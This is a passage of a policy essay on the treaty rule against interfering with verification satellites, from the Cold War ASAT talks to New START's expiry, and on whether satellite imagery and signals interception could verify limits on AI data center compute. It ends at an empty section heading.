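On 18 January 1977, two days before leaving office, President Gerald Ford ordered the Pentagon to develop a nonnuclear anti-satellite weapon. Until 1975 the United States had kept nuclear-armed missiles on Johnston Island in the Pacific for use against satellites, but a nuclear explosion in space could damage American satellites too. The United States wanted the new weapon mainly to destroy the Soviet satellites that located American warships. Deterring attacks on American satellites was not the main purpose,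 because the United States relied on satellites more than the Soviet Union did and so stood to lose more if the two began destroying them.

Soviet ocean-surveillance satellites had little to do with verifying SALT I, so the Americans could plan to attack them in a war without necessarily planning to break the ban on interference. But a weapon able to hit one of them could also hit a photographic satellite at a similar height.

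President Jimmy Carter continued the anti-satellite program while trying to negotiate limits with the Soviets. Delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern early in 1979 and in Vienna that spring. American agencies disagreed about whether to seek a ban on the weapons themselves, which would have been hard to verify, or only on attacks. The Soviets wanted to restrict the American space shuttle because it would be able to approach and retrieve satellites. They did not want to protect other countries' satellites, and they wanted to keep a right to act against satellites they considered hostile.

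That last demand could have left the Americans worse off than the 1972 text did. If Moscow could decide which satellites were hostile, it could revive the old distinction between verification and espionage and apply it to any satellite it disliked. The two governments did not settle these differences. The talks did not resume after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the Soviets began testing again in April 1980.

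### Who gained from the vague wording

Graybeal testified that he knew of no Soviet violation of either 1972 agreement. The only clear breach he recognized was of a procedure the commission had added later. In early 1976, before the Americans could complain, the Soviets admitted that they had missed the deadline for dismantling 41 old missile launchers. Buchheim wrote that in every case the Americans had raised, either the Soviets had stopped the activity or new information had removed the concern.

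Melvin Laird, the former secretary of defense, accused the Soviet Union in *Reader's Digest* of having "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously" violated its treaties. Graybeal replied that Laird had stretched the facts, and the evidence on missile launchers supports Graybeal. The columnist Jack Anderson had reported that the Soviets exceeded their limit in 1975 and lied about dismantling launchers in 1976. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that the Soviets had missed the deadline, but that the agency had no evidence that they had ever had more working launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed.

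Senator John Glenn had a better criticism, which did not depend on catching anyone cheating. He thought the United States was repeating a mistake it had made in 1972. When the Soviets refused to accept a definition, the Americans often announced their own and hoped the Soviets would respect it. They did this in 1972 with the size of a "heavy" missile, and the Soviets then deployed the SS-19, which was larger than the American statement allowed but violated nothing they had signed. SALT II made the SS-19 the dividing line between light and heavy missiles but did not give its weight. The Americans supplied figures of 90,000 kilograms at launch and 3,600 kilograms of throw-weight, and the Soviets stayed silent. McCrory said the figures were meant only for a new American missile.

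Vague wording also tended to help the more secretive country. Graybeal noted that the Soviets could check on an old Titan silo by reading county records or driving out to look at it. The Americans could do neither in the Soviet Union, so they lost more whenever the Soviets found a lawful way to hide something from a satellite. Still, the Soviets did not win every argument. The Minuteman shelters were at least as defensible as the Soviet net, and the Americans gave them up too.

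The critics had a strong case about concealment, especially of telemetry, but a much weaker one about interference. The Americans could not easily prove a telemetry violation without revealing what they knew. In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan sent Congress a list of Soviet violations and probable violations of arms control agreements. It included the encryption of telemetry but no attack on an American satellite.

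## Which states the rule binds today

Neither of the 1972 agreements is still in force. The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, and in December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which ended six months later. The non-interference rule outlasted both because negotiators kept copying it into new treaties. Krepon (2010) reviewed each of these treaties in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, but most of those in force when he wrote have since lapsed.

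| Treaty | Parties | Article | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold Test Ban (1974) | United States, Soviet Union (now Russia) | II | Apparently still in force |
| SALT II (1979) | United States, Soviet Union | XV | Never entered into force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (1987) | United States, Soviet Union and its successors | XII | Ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew |
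| Conventional Forces in Europe (1990) | 30 states in NATO and the former Soviet bloc | XV | Russia left in November 2023, and the NATO parties suspended it |
| START I (1991) | United States, Soviet Union and its successors | IX | Expired in December 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (1996) | Open to all states, with more than 180 signatories | IV | Not in force; the United States and China never ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 |
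| New START (2010) | United States, Russia | X | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

Krepon was writing while the US Senate decided whether to approve New START. He warned that if it refused, the rule would depend on the Threshold Test Ban, which either party can end every five years, and on two treaties that Moscow might leave. The Senate approved New START that December, and the treaty carried the rule for another fifteen years. Those other two treaties have since collapsed, so the rule's legal basis is now somewhat weaker than the one he warned about.

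The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, also bans interference with the other side's means of verification. It came up for renewal in December 2025, and neither government is known to have given notice to end it, so the ban appears to remain in force. The Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* therefore slightly overstates the change when it describes the formal prohibitions on interference as expiring with New START.

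It is unclear how much the surviving clause protects. It covers sensors that check the limit on tests. Seismic stations do most of the checking, though satellites also watch the test sites for signs of preparation. If the clause protects a satellite along its whole orbit, as the 1972 wording suggests, an American satellite that photographs the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya is still protected when it passes over Russian missile fields. A Russian lawyer could argue that no treaty now limits the missiles in those fields, so nobody is verifying anything there. That argument is stronger than it would have been in 1972. The Threshold Test Ban also has no rule against concealment, so neither country now appears to have a treaty duty to leave its missiles visible to the other's satellites.

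### What followed New START

No treaty replaced New START. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year. President Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). On 11 February, six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the numerical limits for as long as the United States did. Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty.

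Putin's offer covered only numerical limits. In *No Extension of the New START Treaty*, Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official defending Trump's decision, correctly objected that the offer included no verification regime. The Russian Foreign Ministry's position, as TASS (2026) reported it, is that the parties are "no longer bound by any obligations or symmetrical declarations" under the treaty, which would include the non-interference rule. Russia had arguably stopped recognizing the rule in 2023, when it suspended the whole treaty.

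On the American side, Sean Wilson, a former White House director of international space policy, interprets the expiry the same way in *A New Era*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Neither government appears to have said publicly whether it will keep following the rule as a matter of policy.

Six months after the expiry, Moscow and Washington still had no dialogue on the subject, according to the Russian business newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Then on 19 November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps to limit arsenals or manage the risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

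The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) argues that losing the rule matters even if nobody is attacking satellites, because analysts who see interference with an early-warning satellite could now suspect that an attack is under way. They could have suspected that while the rule held, as the gas-fire scare of 1975 showed. But a government that dazzled a satellite in peacetime was then breaking a treaty, which gave it a reason not to try and gave the other side a way to complain. New START had a commission for such complaints, which lapsed with the treaty. If minor interference becomes more common, analysts will have more incidents to interpret and no agreed forum for asking about them.

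### China's position

China was never a party to the US-Soviet or US-Russian treaties. It signed only one treaty in the table, the Comprehensive Test Ban, and has not ratified it. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must not defeat its purpose. A nuclear test explosion would clearly do that, and American officials accuse China of having resumed testing. Blinding one satellite probably would not, because the test ban relies mainly on an international network of seismic and other stations. China's signature therefore gives other countries' satellites very little protection.

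It isn't clear that China accepts the thinking behind the rule either. During the test-ban negotiations, it resisted letting states use their own intelligence as grounds for demanding an inspection. The resulting treaty article allows information from national technical means (NTM) only if a state gathers it with respect for the sovereignty of others, a condition the 1972 texts did not include.

China can also interfere with satellites. In January 2007 it destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an American research center, reports that analysts have found five bases in Xinjiang with lasers for dazzling satellites. Even if the 1972 rule had bound China, it would have allowed it to have both the missile and the lasers, just as it allowed the Soviet Union to have its anti-satellite weapon.

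China does have some obligations under the Outer Space Treaty, which it joined in 1983. It must respect other states' freedom to use space and consult them before doing anything there that it expects to cause them harmful interference. But a duty to consult is much weaker than a promise not to blind a satellite.

China's nuclear arsenal is growing fast, which could make its government either more or less willing to tolerate satellite observation. Wilson cites the Pentagon's finding that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and is on track for more than 1,000 by 2030. A government with a small arsenal has good reason to fear that satellites will find its mobile missiles. Once it is confident that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike, it can tolerate observation more easily, much as Moscow could by 1972. China also has a large satellite fleet at risk. Wilson thinks China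 and the United States have the most to lose from irresponsible behavior in space, and suggests that they hold talks on interference with sensitive satellites.

In February 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, repeated that his country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage and that Russia and the United States must cut first. Xi left that condition out of his published remarks in Shenzhen in November, but the omission may mean little. Trump told Fox News the same morning that when China was asked to stop building weapons, it asked whether he would give up 2,000. The last US-Chinese talks on nuclear arms were in November 2023, and no more followed because China objected to American arms sales to Taiwan. Any promise about satellites, whether to protect the monitoring of missiles or of AI data centers, would have to survive disputes like that one.

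### Is the rule customary law?

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but customary international law can also bind states that never joined. If the non-interference rule had become custom, China would have to respect it and the end of New START would matter much less. *The Relationship Between the Remote Sensing Principles and Customary International Law* (2016) explains that a rule becomes custom only if states generally follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it.

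Observing from orbit passes this test fairly easily. Governments argued about it for a time, but *Conflict on the Final Frontier* (Brown 2020) reports that lawyers now generally accept reconnaissance from space as lawful. Brown was a US Air Force lawyer assigned to the Space Force, which benefits from this view, but state practice supports it, since many countries fly such satellites and the Soviet campaign to outlaw them ended in 1963. The UN's Remote Sensing Principles of 1986 add limited support, because they are a resolution rather than a treaty and deal with natural resources, land use and the environment.

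The lawfulness of satellite observation does not by itself oblige other states to allow it. A ship may lawfully photograph a naval base from the high seas. The base commander may put up screens to block the view, but other rules forbid sinking the ship. Shining a laser into the camera falls between those two responses, and the lawfulness of the photography does not settle whether the commander may do it.

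There is a reasonable argument that customary international law already restrains attacks on satellites. Koplow (2009), in *ASAT-isfaction*, concludes that custom has created a meaningful but not comprehensive system of control over anti-satellite weapons. Half a century of treaties repeating the rule also supports this view, as does the absence of any known case in which one superpower destroyed the other's satellite. The book chapter *Anti-satellite Weapons and International Law* observes that bans on particular weapons can arise quickly and bind everyone. Its example is poison gas, which the German army released near Ypres in April 1915 and a protocol banned in 1925.

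The 1925 gas protocol was open to every state, and a great many joined. The non-interference rule appeared mostly in treaties between two governments, so it is little evidence of what other states thought the law was. Even for those two, the repetition is ambiguous. They may have kept writing the rule down because they believed it was already law, or because they thought it would bind nobody unless they did. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is better evidence because many states signed it, but it has never entered into force, and three of the most important space powers, the United States, Russia and China, are not bound by it. India, which has also tested an anti-satellite weapon, never signed.

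Restraint alone is also weak evidence of a customary rule. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that abstaining from an act creates custom only if states abstain because they feel obliged to. The Soviet Union had other reasons for leaving American satellites alone, including fear for its own. In the talks of 1978 and 1979, it wanted to keep a right to act against satellites it considered hostile, which suggests it didn't believe the law already protected them.

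On balance, the duty not to obstruct has not become customary law, at least for jamming and dazzling. Destroying a satellite is different, because the general law on the use of force applies regardless of the NTM clauses. O'Meara, in *Self-defence in outer space*, turns to that law because attempts to control anti-satellite weapons have failed. The law is less certain on milder interference. Brown notes that lawyers disagree about whether interfering with a satellite could ever count as a use of force. Robison (2022), in *Legality of Non-kinetic ASAT Weapons*, finds space law, telecommunications law and custom all too vague to deal with weapons that disable satellites without hitting them. The telecommunications rules do prohibit harmful radio interference, but they leave states free to use military radio equipment as they choose.

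If jamming a satellite breaks international law, the state that owns the satellite may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal. These must be temporary and proportionate and must not involve force. Brown thinks that is too little and proposes letting the victim disable the jammer or laser itself, by force if necessary, provided this creates no debris. But many jammers and lasers are on the ground in the offending country, and bombing one would look to that country like the start of a war.

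The end of New START also weakens Koplow's later argument that debris from anti-satellite tests breaks the NTM clauses, because far fewer treaties with those clauses are now in force.

### Commercial satellites

None of the treaties in the table mentions commercial satellites. In 1972 only governments could photograph a missile field from orbit, but companies now do it every day and sell the images to almost anyone. The clauses protect "national" means that a state has "at its disposal". A government with a contract for a company's images can argue that the company's satellite is at its disposal. The other side can respond that a private satellite that also serves farmers and newspapers is not a "national" means. No treaty body is known to have settled the question.

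Silverstein (2023), in *Verifying Compliance*, points out that outside parties have rarely helped verify arms treaties. He says commercial services could give states without good satellites the data to check a treaty for themselves. He also sees a risk that companies would gain undue influence over how governments behave under a treaty. For instance, a company might publish a picture of a suspected violation before any government had decided to raise it.

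Commercial satellites have some legal protection. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a state is responsible for what its companies do in space and keeps jurisdiction over the satellites it registers, so an attack on an American company's satellite would be a dispute with the United States. The protection is weaker in wartime, because warring states may attack military objectives, and a commercial satellite that finds targets for an army can become one. In October 2022, a Russian diplomat told the United Nations that "quasi-civilian" satellites helping Ukraine might be legitimate targets for retaliation. Koplow has argued that the United States itself breaks the law of war by combining military and civilian functions on the same satellites. *State Practice and Military Objectives* (Beaulieu, 2023) takes up this argument.

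### A global treaty against interference

*How Satellites Can Save Arms Control*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article reprinted by Al Majalla, proposes a global treaty that would deal with both China and the companies by forbidding peacetime interference with any government or commercial satellite. The treaty would not limit weapons. Every major power could keep watching the others' forces, which, according to the article, should discourage surprise moves and unnecessary arms building. Satellites would carry cheap sensors to detect jamming or lasers, and an international body or an association of operators would compare the readings with actual satellite failures and publish confirmed cases of interference. If Russia and China refused to join, the United States could start with its allies.

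The article concedes that nobody could enforce such a treaty in wartime, but argues that under the treaty, attacking a satellite in a crisis would clearly signal that the attacker meant to escalate. It also expects resistance from Russia and China, which have weaker commercial space industries and prefer their own draft treaty, which would ban weapons placed in space but not their ground-based anti-satellite weapons.

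Silverstein's findings suggest that a treaty protecting satellites would be hard to verify. States that distrust each other each need to check compliance for themselves, and he judged in 2023 that no state had a comprehensive picture of what happens in orbit. Negotiators of a ban on destroying satellites would also have to agree on where "disabling" ends and "destroying" begins. A ban on all interference avoids that question but raises the harder problem of proving that a brief loss of signal was deliberate.

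A more basic objection is that the proposal drops half of the 1972 exchange. Moscow promised to leave American satellites alone as part of an agreement that also limited American missiles and missile defenses. China would promise to leave both American satellites and the companies' satellites alone, with no limit on the forces that use the images. In return, its own satellites would be protected. That has some value, but China already has most of that protection in peacetime, because Washington has many satellites to lose and doesn't want to start a contest. Starting with American allies would not help much, since they were unlikely to interfere anyway.

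### Satellites in place of inspectors

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists published before New START expired, proposes preserving the treaty's limits, restoring its data exchanges and renewing the non-interference rule. Because Russia no longer admits inspectors, the plan would replace them with "cooperative technical means", in which each side would deliberately show its weapons to the other's satellites.

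Under one proposed arrangement, a country would open its missile silos as a satellite passed over to show whether they held missiles. Mobile launchers and bombers would carry individual markings that a satellite could read. Crews would also expose the top of a missile during an agreed pass so that the other side could count its warheads. Satellites could not tell a real warhead from a decoy, so the count would give only the maximum number of warheads on the missile. The arrangement could be a treaty or an informal understanding, and its designers hope the informal version might attract China and other nuclear states.

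The upper limit holds only for the moment of the photograph. A crew could add warheads after the satellite passed, so the watching side would need to choose missiles at short notice and repeat its requests often. New START's inspectors had a similar task, but they could stand next to the missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the treaty's inspections and data exchanges supplied information that no other method could. Várdai (2023), in *Felderítőeszközök alkalmazása a nukleáris…*, a Hungarian study of reconnaissance and disarmament, likewise concludes that satellites cannot completely replace inspectors. The plan's designers accept that some uncertainty would remain, but they argue that inspections are not available and that a treaty requiring inspections would be much harder to negotiate.

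That answer is reasonable, but the plan would also give an attacker targeting intelligence. Open silo doors show which silos are empty and not worth a warhead, and marked launchers are easier to follow from one photograph to the next. New START also revealed some of this information through data exchanges and up to eighteen inspections a year, but the United States and Russia accepted this because they had submarines at sea. China has fewer submarines and more reason to hide its launchers, so it might well refuse.

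The plan would also depend more heavily on the non-interference rule than New START did. While New START inspectors were visiting, they could have partly made up for the loss of a satellite. Without inspectors, a government could stop the other side from checking anything by blinding the right satellite for a few weeks.

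## What satellites and signals interception can show about an AI data center

Satellites were well suited to monitoring the 1972 Interim Agreement because most of what it limited was missile silos, which analysts could count in photographs. An AI data center is much bigger than a silo and just as easy to photograph, but an AI agreement would probably limit computing power. The chips that supply it are under a roof, so analysts have to estimate what is inside, mainly from the power and cooling equipment outside.

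The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published in 2026, tested how much an analyst can learn from commercial satellite photographs. A trained imagery analyst followed the construction of one data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and identified the equipment at a finished one, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. Both are very large, and the study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW) because smaller ones may occupy an ordinary city building.

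The research group Epoch AI keeps a public directory of large AI data centers and uses photographs like these to estimate each site's power and computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

### Buildings, power and cooling

The main hall is usually the largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof. Many warehouses also look like this, but they are more likely to have trucks and loading bays around their edges.

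Analysts learn more while the building is going up. On 21 April 2025 Khazna, the company building the Ajman data center, announced that its steel structures were complete. A photograph from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and in late August the steel was at best nearly complete. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures." But it had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and it later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the photographs much better.

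Before the roof goes on, a photograph may also show how the rows of computer racks will be laid out, and so roughly how many racks will fit. A finished building changes very little, so the Federation of American Scientists study rates satellite photographs as good for tracking construction but poor for following operations or finding a data center whose location is unknown.

A substation converts power from the grid for use on the site, and its size suggests how much power the site can draw. In Memphis, the local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one substation at Colossus. The analyst saw another of about the same size, inferred that it would supply about 150 MW more, and found that this matched the utility's plans. The inference depended on the published figure for the first substation. Elsewhere, a substation next to a data center may serve a different customer, and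 in China and the UAE it may be inside a building.

Power lines can also reveal a site. Even public satellite images show the lines that supply very large users of electricity, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. But aluminum smelters and desalination plants need comparable power. The researchers suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to make sure nobody has secretly turned it into a data center. A government could bury the lines, though satellites would probably detect the digging.

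Backup generators look like rows of long boxes beside the hall. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less. Gas turbines, which some sites use as their main power supply, are larger and have round exhaust stacks.

Counting turbines exposed a violation at Colossus. In 2024 xAI was eligible for permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. It won approval for 15 permanent turbines that July, and a satellite image from October showed 12. This is the study's best example of verification. Like counting silos, it worked because the rule limited the number of large objects standing outdoors.

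Cooling equipment is the most useful feature for estimating computing power, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans and compares them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment uses. The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch multiplies the result by 1.2 to 1.4, depending on the operator, to get the power for the whole site.

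At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW of cooling. Most estimates are not that close, and Epoch expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

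Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes much larger errors. When Epoch mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but a government that wanted to hide a site could accept the extra cost.

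Measuring the heat itself might avoid some of these problems. SatVu's thermal satellite HotSat-2, launched on 30 March 2026, can resolve details of about 3.5 meters. At that resolution, warm roofs, chillers and substations would probably show up, though the Federation of American Scientists study leaves testing this to future research. Heat would help show that a site is running, which is hard to tell from an ordinary photograph, but not that it is a data center, since smelters and factories are hot too.

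Epoch sometimes uses drones to take thermal images and video of sites. Flying a drone over a rival's territory would violate its airspace, as U-2 flights did.

### From cooling fans to chips at Horinger

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch published a long report on it on 6 November 2026 and a condensed version six days later. Cottier and Bye (2026) explain in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* how they estimated the campus's computing capacity from satellite photographs.

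The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the North zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded those buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips. They counted the cooling units on four finished buildings in the other two zones and estimated that the units could support 286 MW of IT power.

They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One photograph showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, some fans had colored ghost images. A satellite camera can record different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the directory's page on the site, lists their current IT power as 170 MW and gives late December as the expected opening date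 for the fourth, a date based partly on a local government announcement.

Epoch could not work out the number or type of chips from the photographs alone. To get from power to the number of chips, it used a published figure for how full the racks in the area were, about 76 percent. It inferred the type of chip from estimates of what Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. Epoch estimated that there were about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia and used by researchers as a standard unit.

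The estimate for Horinger was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. The range is narrow enough to show that Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2. But if an agreement limited each site to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the estimate would not show whether Huawei was complying.

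How much computing a site gets from its power depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW of IT power, or 0.85 kilowatts for each. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each because its Huawei chips are less efficient. If Horinger's three working buildings held the same Nvidia chips as Colossus 2, 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the fans on the roof would look the same.

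Huawei probably uses its own chips at its own site, but it is riskier to assume that other data centers in China use Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the computing capacity smuggled into the country through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. An analyst who assumed that a building full of smuggled Nvidia chips held Chinese ones could underestimate its capacity by more than half.

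In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number, type or power consumption of the chips in a data center. They now look too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling, but they were right about the number and type of chips. Cottier and Bye's estimate depends on sales data and company statements, which a government could withhold or falsify.

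### How large a site has to be before satellites can find it

One H100 chip draws 700 watts. Adding Epoch's standard allowance for the rest of the server and other computing equipment brings this to about 1.2 kilowatts, and cooling and power losses add at least another fifth. Estimates vary, but 1.4 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable round figure for an efficient site. The table applies this figure to three sizes of data center and compares the results with the power drawn by the chips at Colossus 2 and Horinger, adding a fifth for cooling in both cases. The last column shows how the MIRI researchers rate satellites and aircraft as a way for one country to check another.

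| H100-equivalents | Using H100s | Using Colossus 2's chips | Using Horinger's chips | Rating by Scher and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 100 MW | 250 MW | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 10 MW | 25 MW | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 1 MW | 2.5 MW | Somewhat useful, but unreliable |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) similarly judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW and may fail below that. As sites get smaller, they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check.

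An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), was less optimistic about the middle row. Scher and Thiergart thought that searching for secret data centers might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but expected that a government could hide 5,000 chips, which would use about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. The difference is probably partly because the 2024 report assumed a government willing to spend billions of dollars on deception. The later rating also covers the much easier task of checking declared sites.

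Finding a data center also doesn't show that it is full of AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and in 2024 AI accounted for less than a fifth of the industry's power use. A site with 10,000 AI chips could pass for an ordinary data center of the same size. It would need much more cooling for its floor area, because AI servers tend to use over ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, but Scher and Thiergart think a determined government could disguise the extra cooling.

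Epoch's search for AI data centers is incomplete even though few companies are trying to hide them. On 3 December 2026, it estimated that its directory covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Some sites are missing because Epoch gives priority to large, recent ones. It usually learns roughly where to look from news reports, company announcements or permits. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched the county for cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. An intelligence agency has more satellites and other sources, but it would find data centers harder to locate in a country that published none of this information.

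A government could also split a large project among small data centers. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each, training one model together. They think this will probably become feasible, and that a state could easily afford it even if it cost 30 percent more than using a single site. Satellites would then have to find 20 sites of about 7 MW each instead of one of 140 MW.

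A country might be able to hide even 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a data center of this size on the seabed is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would have a good chance of detecting its construction if they watched the fabrication yards and cable-laying ships, but finding the finished site would be much harder. According to the paper, a data center in a mine would be easier to maintain, and one in an ordinary industrial building would be easier still to set up, since trucks and workers arriving there would not look unusual. A converted smelter's power use and heat would also attract less suspicion, because analysts already expect both from a smelter.

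How much this matters depends on the compute limit. MIRI's proposed agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. If each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would reach that limit in about 12 days. Satellites would therefore be unreliable for detecting a site that could break the limit in two weeks. They would be much more reliable under a looser limit that a site would need 100,000 chips to break in a reasonable time.

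Better chips will make every row of the table harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 a year. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 13 MW in five years instead of 140 MW, which is close to where satellites start to become unreliable. The chips at Colossus 2 have improved on the H100 much more slowly than that, so the drop may take longer. But better training methods also reduce the number of operations a model needs, by a factor of about three a year according to Scher and Thiergart. A limit that satellites could help enforce today might have to become much stricter within a few years to prevent the same kind of model, and satellites would be less useful for checking the stricter limit.

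### Why a photograph cannot show what the chips are doing

A company can use the same AI chips to train a new model or to run an existing one for its customers. Huawei says the servers at Horinger are suitable for both. Both jobs use power and produce heat, and an analyst looking at the roof sees the same fans. Moving fans show that the cooling is on, but a photograph doesn't give their speed, so the analyst can't tell from it how hard the chips are working.

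Epoch therefore has to rely on what companies choose to reveal. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another site in Inner Mongolia, which may be slightly larger than Horinger. Epoch's information about training there comes from VNET, the operator, and Epoch says only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be the user of the chips. At Colossus 2, Epoch lists three users: SpaceX's AI division, Anthropic and Cursor. Even if analysts knew exactly how many chips a shared site had, they would not know whose work each chip was doing on a given day.

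Continuous measurements of power might reveal more than occasional photographs, since different kinds of work can use electricity in different patterns. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work against a government trying to deceive the inspectors, for example by running other tasks to smooth out the pattern. They think classifying the work would be more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which satellites cannot provide.

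Satellites are therefore much better suited to checking a limit on the size of data centers than a limit on what companies do with them. An AI agreement could limit power capacity or the number of large sites, just as the Interim Agreement limited launchers and not warheads. But such a limit would restrict ordinary uses of AI, such as answering customers' questions, as much as the training that the agreement's supporters worry about.

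### Signals interception

American listening posts could collect Soviet telemetry because a missile in flight could send its readings only by radio.

A satellite or a listening post across the border would pick up almost none of a data center's traffic. The data center communicates with the outside world mostly through fiber-optic cables rather than by radio, and much of that traffic is encrypted. During training, the heaviest traffic usually runs between chips in the same building and never leaves the site.

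Signals interception could still pick up other communications. Construction crews use radios and phones, and some remote sites may use microwave or satellite links. Thousands of people build, supply and run a large data center, including chip vendors and cooling technicians, and some of them discuss it over channels that an intelligence agency can intercept. A message about a large order of chips could point to an undeclared site. Interception would mainly help an agency decide where to aim its satellite cameras.

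An agency with access to a cable, perhaps through the company that owns it, could see how much data was moving, when, and between which places, without breaking the encryption. A data center that answers questions sends out many small replies, while one that shares a training run with other sites has to exchange far more data with them, often at regular intervals. Scher and Thiergart rely on this difference when they propose restricting the connections between groups of chips so that they can carry text answers but not the data exchanged in training.

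These patterns are weak evidence on their own. Companies also move large backups between sites, and a government could send meaningless data to disguise the pattern. Some distributed training methods exchange data less often, which would leave less traffic to notice. If all the training happens in one building, an observer on the cable might see very little.

To read the contents, an agency would normally have to break into the operator's computers or recruit someone who works there. That could reveal what no satellite can, including which model the chips are training and how many operations the run has used. But it is very different from recording a signal, because someone who can read a training run from inside the network may also be able to corrupt or delete it. An American antenna in Turkey could not alter the Soviet missile whose signals it recorded. A company that discovers an intruder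 in its network has no good way of knowing whether the intruder meant to read the run or damage it.

Proposals for AI agreements tend to blur the distinction between intercepting signals and breaking into computers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six would use satellites to look for hidden data centers. Only two would use "cyber/signals intelligence," which they treat as a single category. Combining the two methods would have mattered little for missiles, because intercepting telemetry did not require breaking into anyone's computers, but getting most of the useful information about a data center does.

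Negotiators also could not easily restrict encryption at data centers the way SALT II restricted it for missile tests. Data centers handle bank payments and private messages, and their owners encrypt traffic to protect it from criminals as well as foreign governments.

### What the same information gives an attacker

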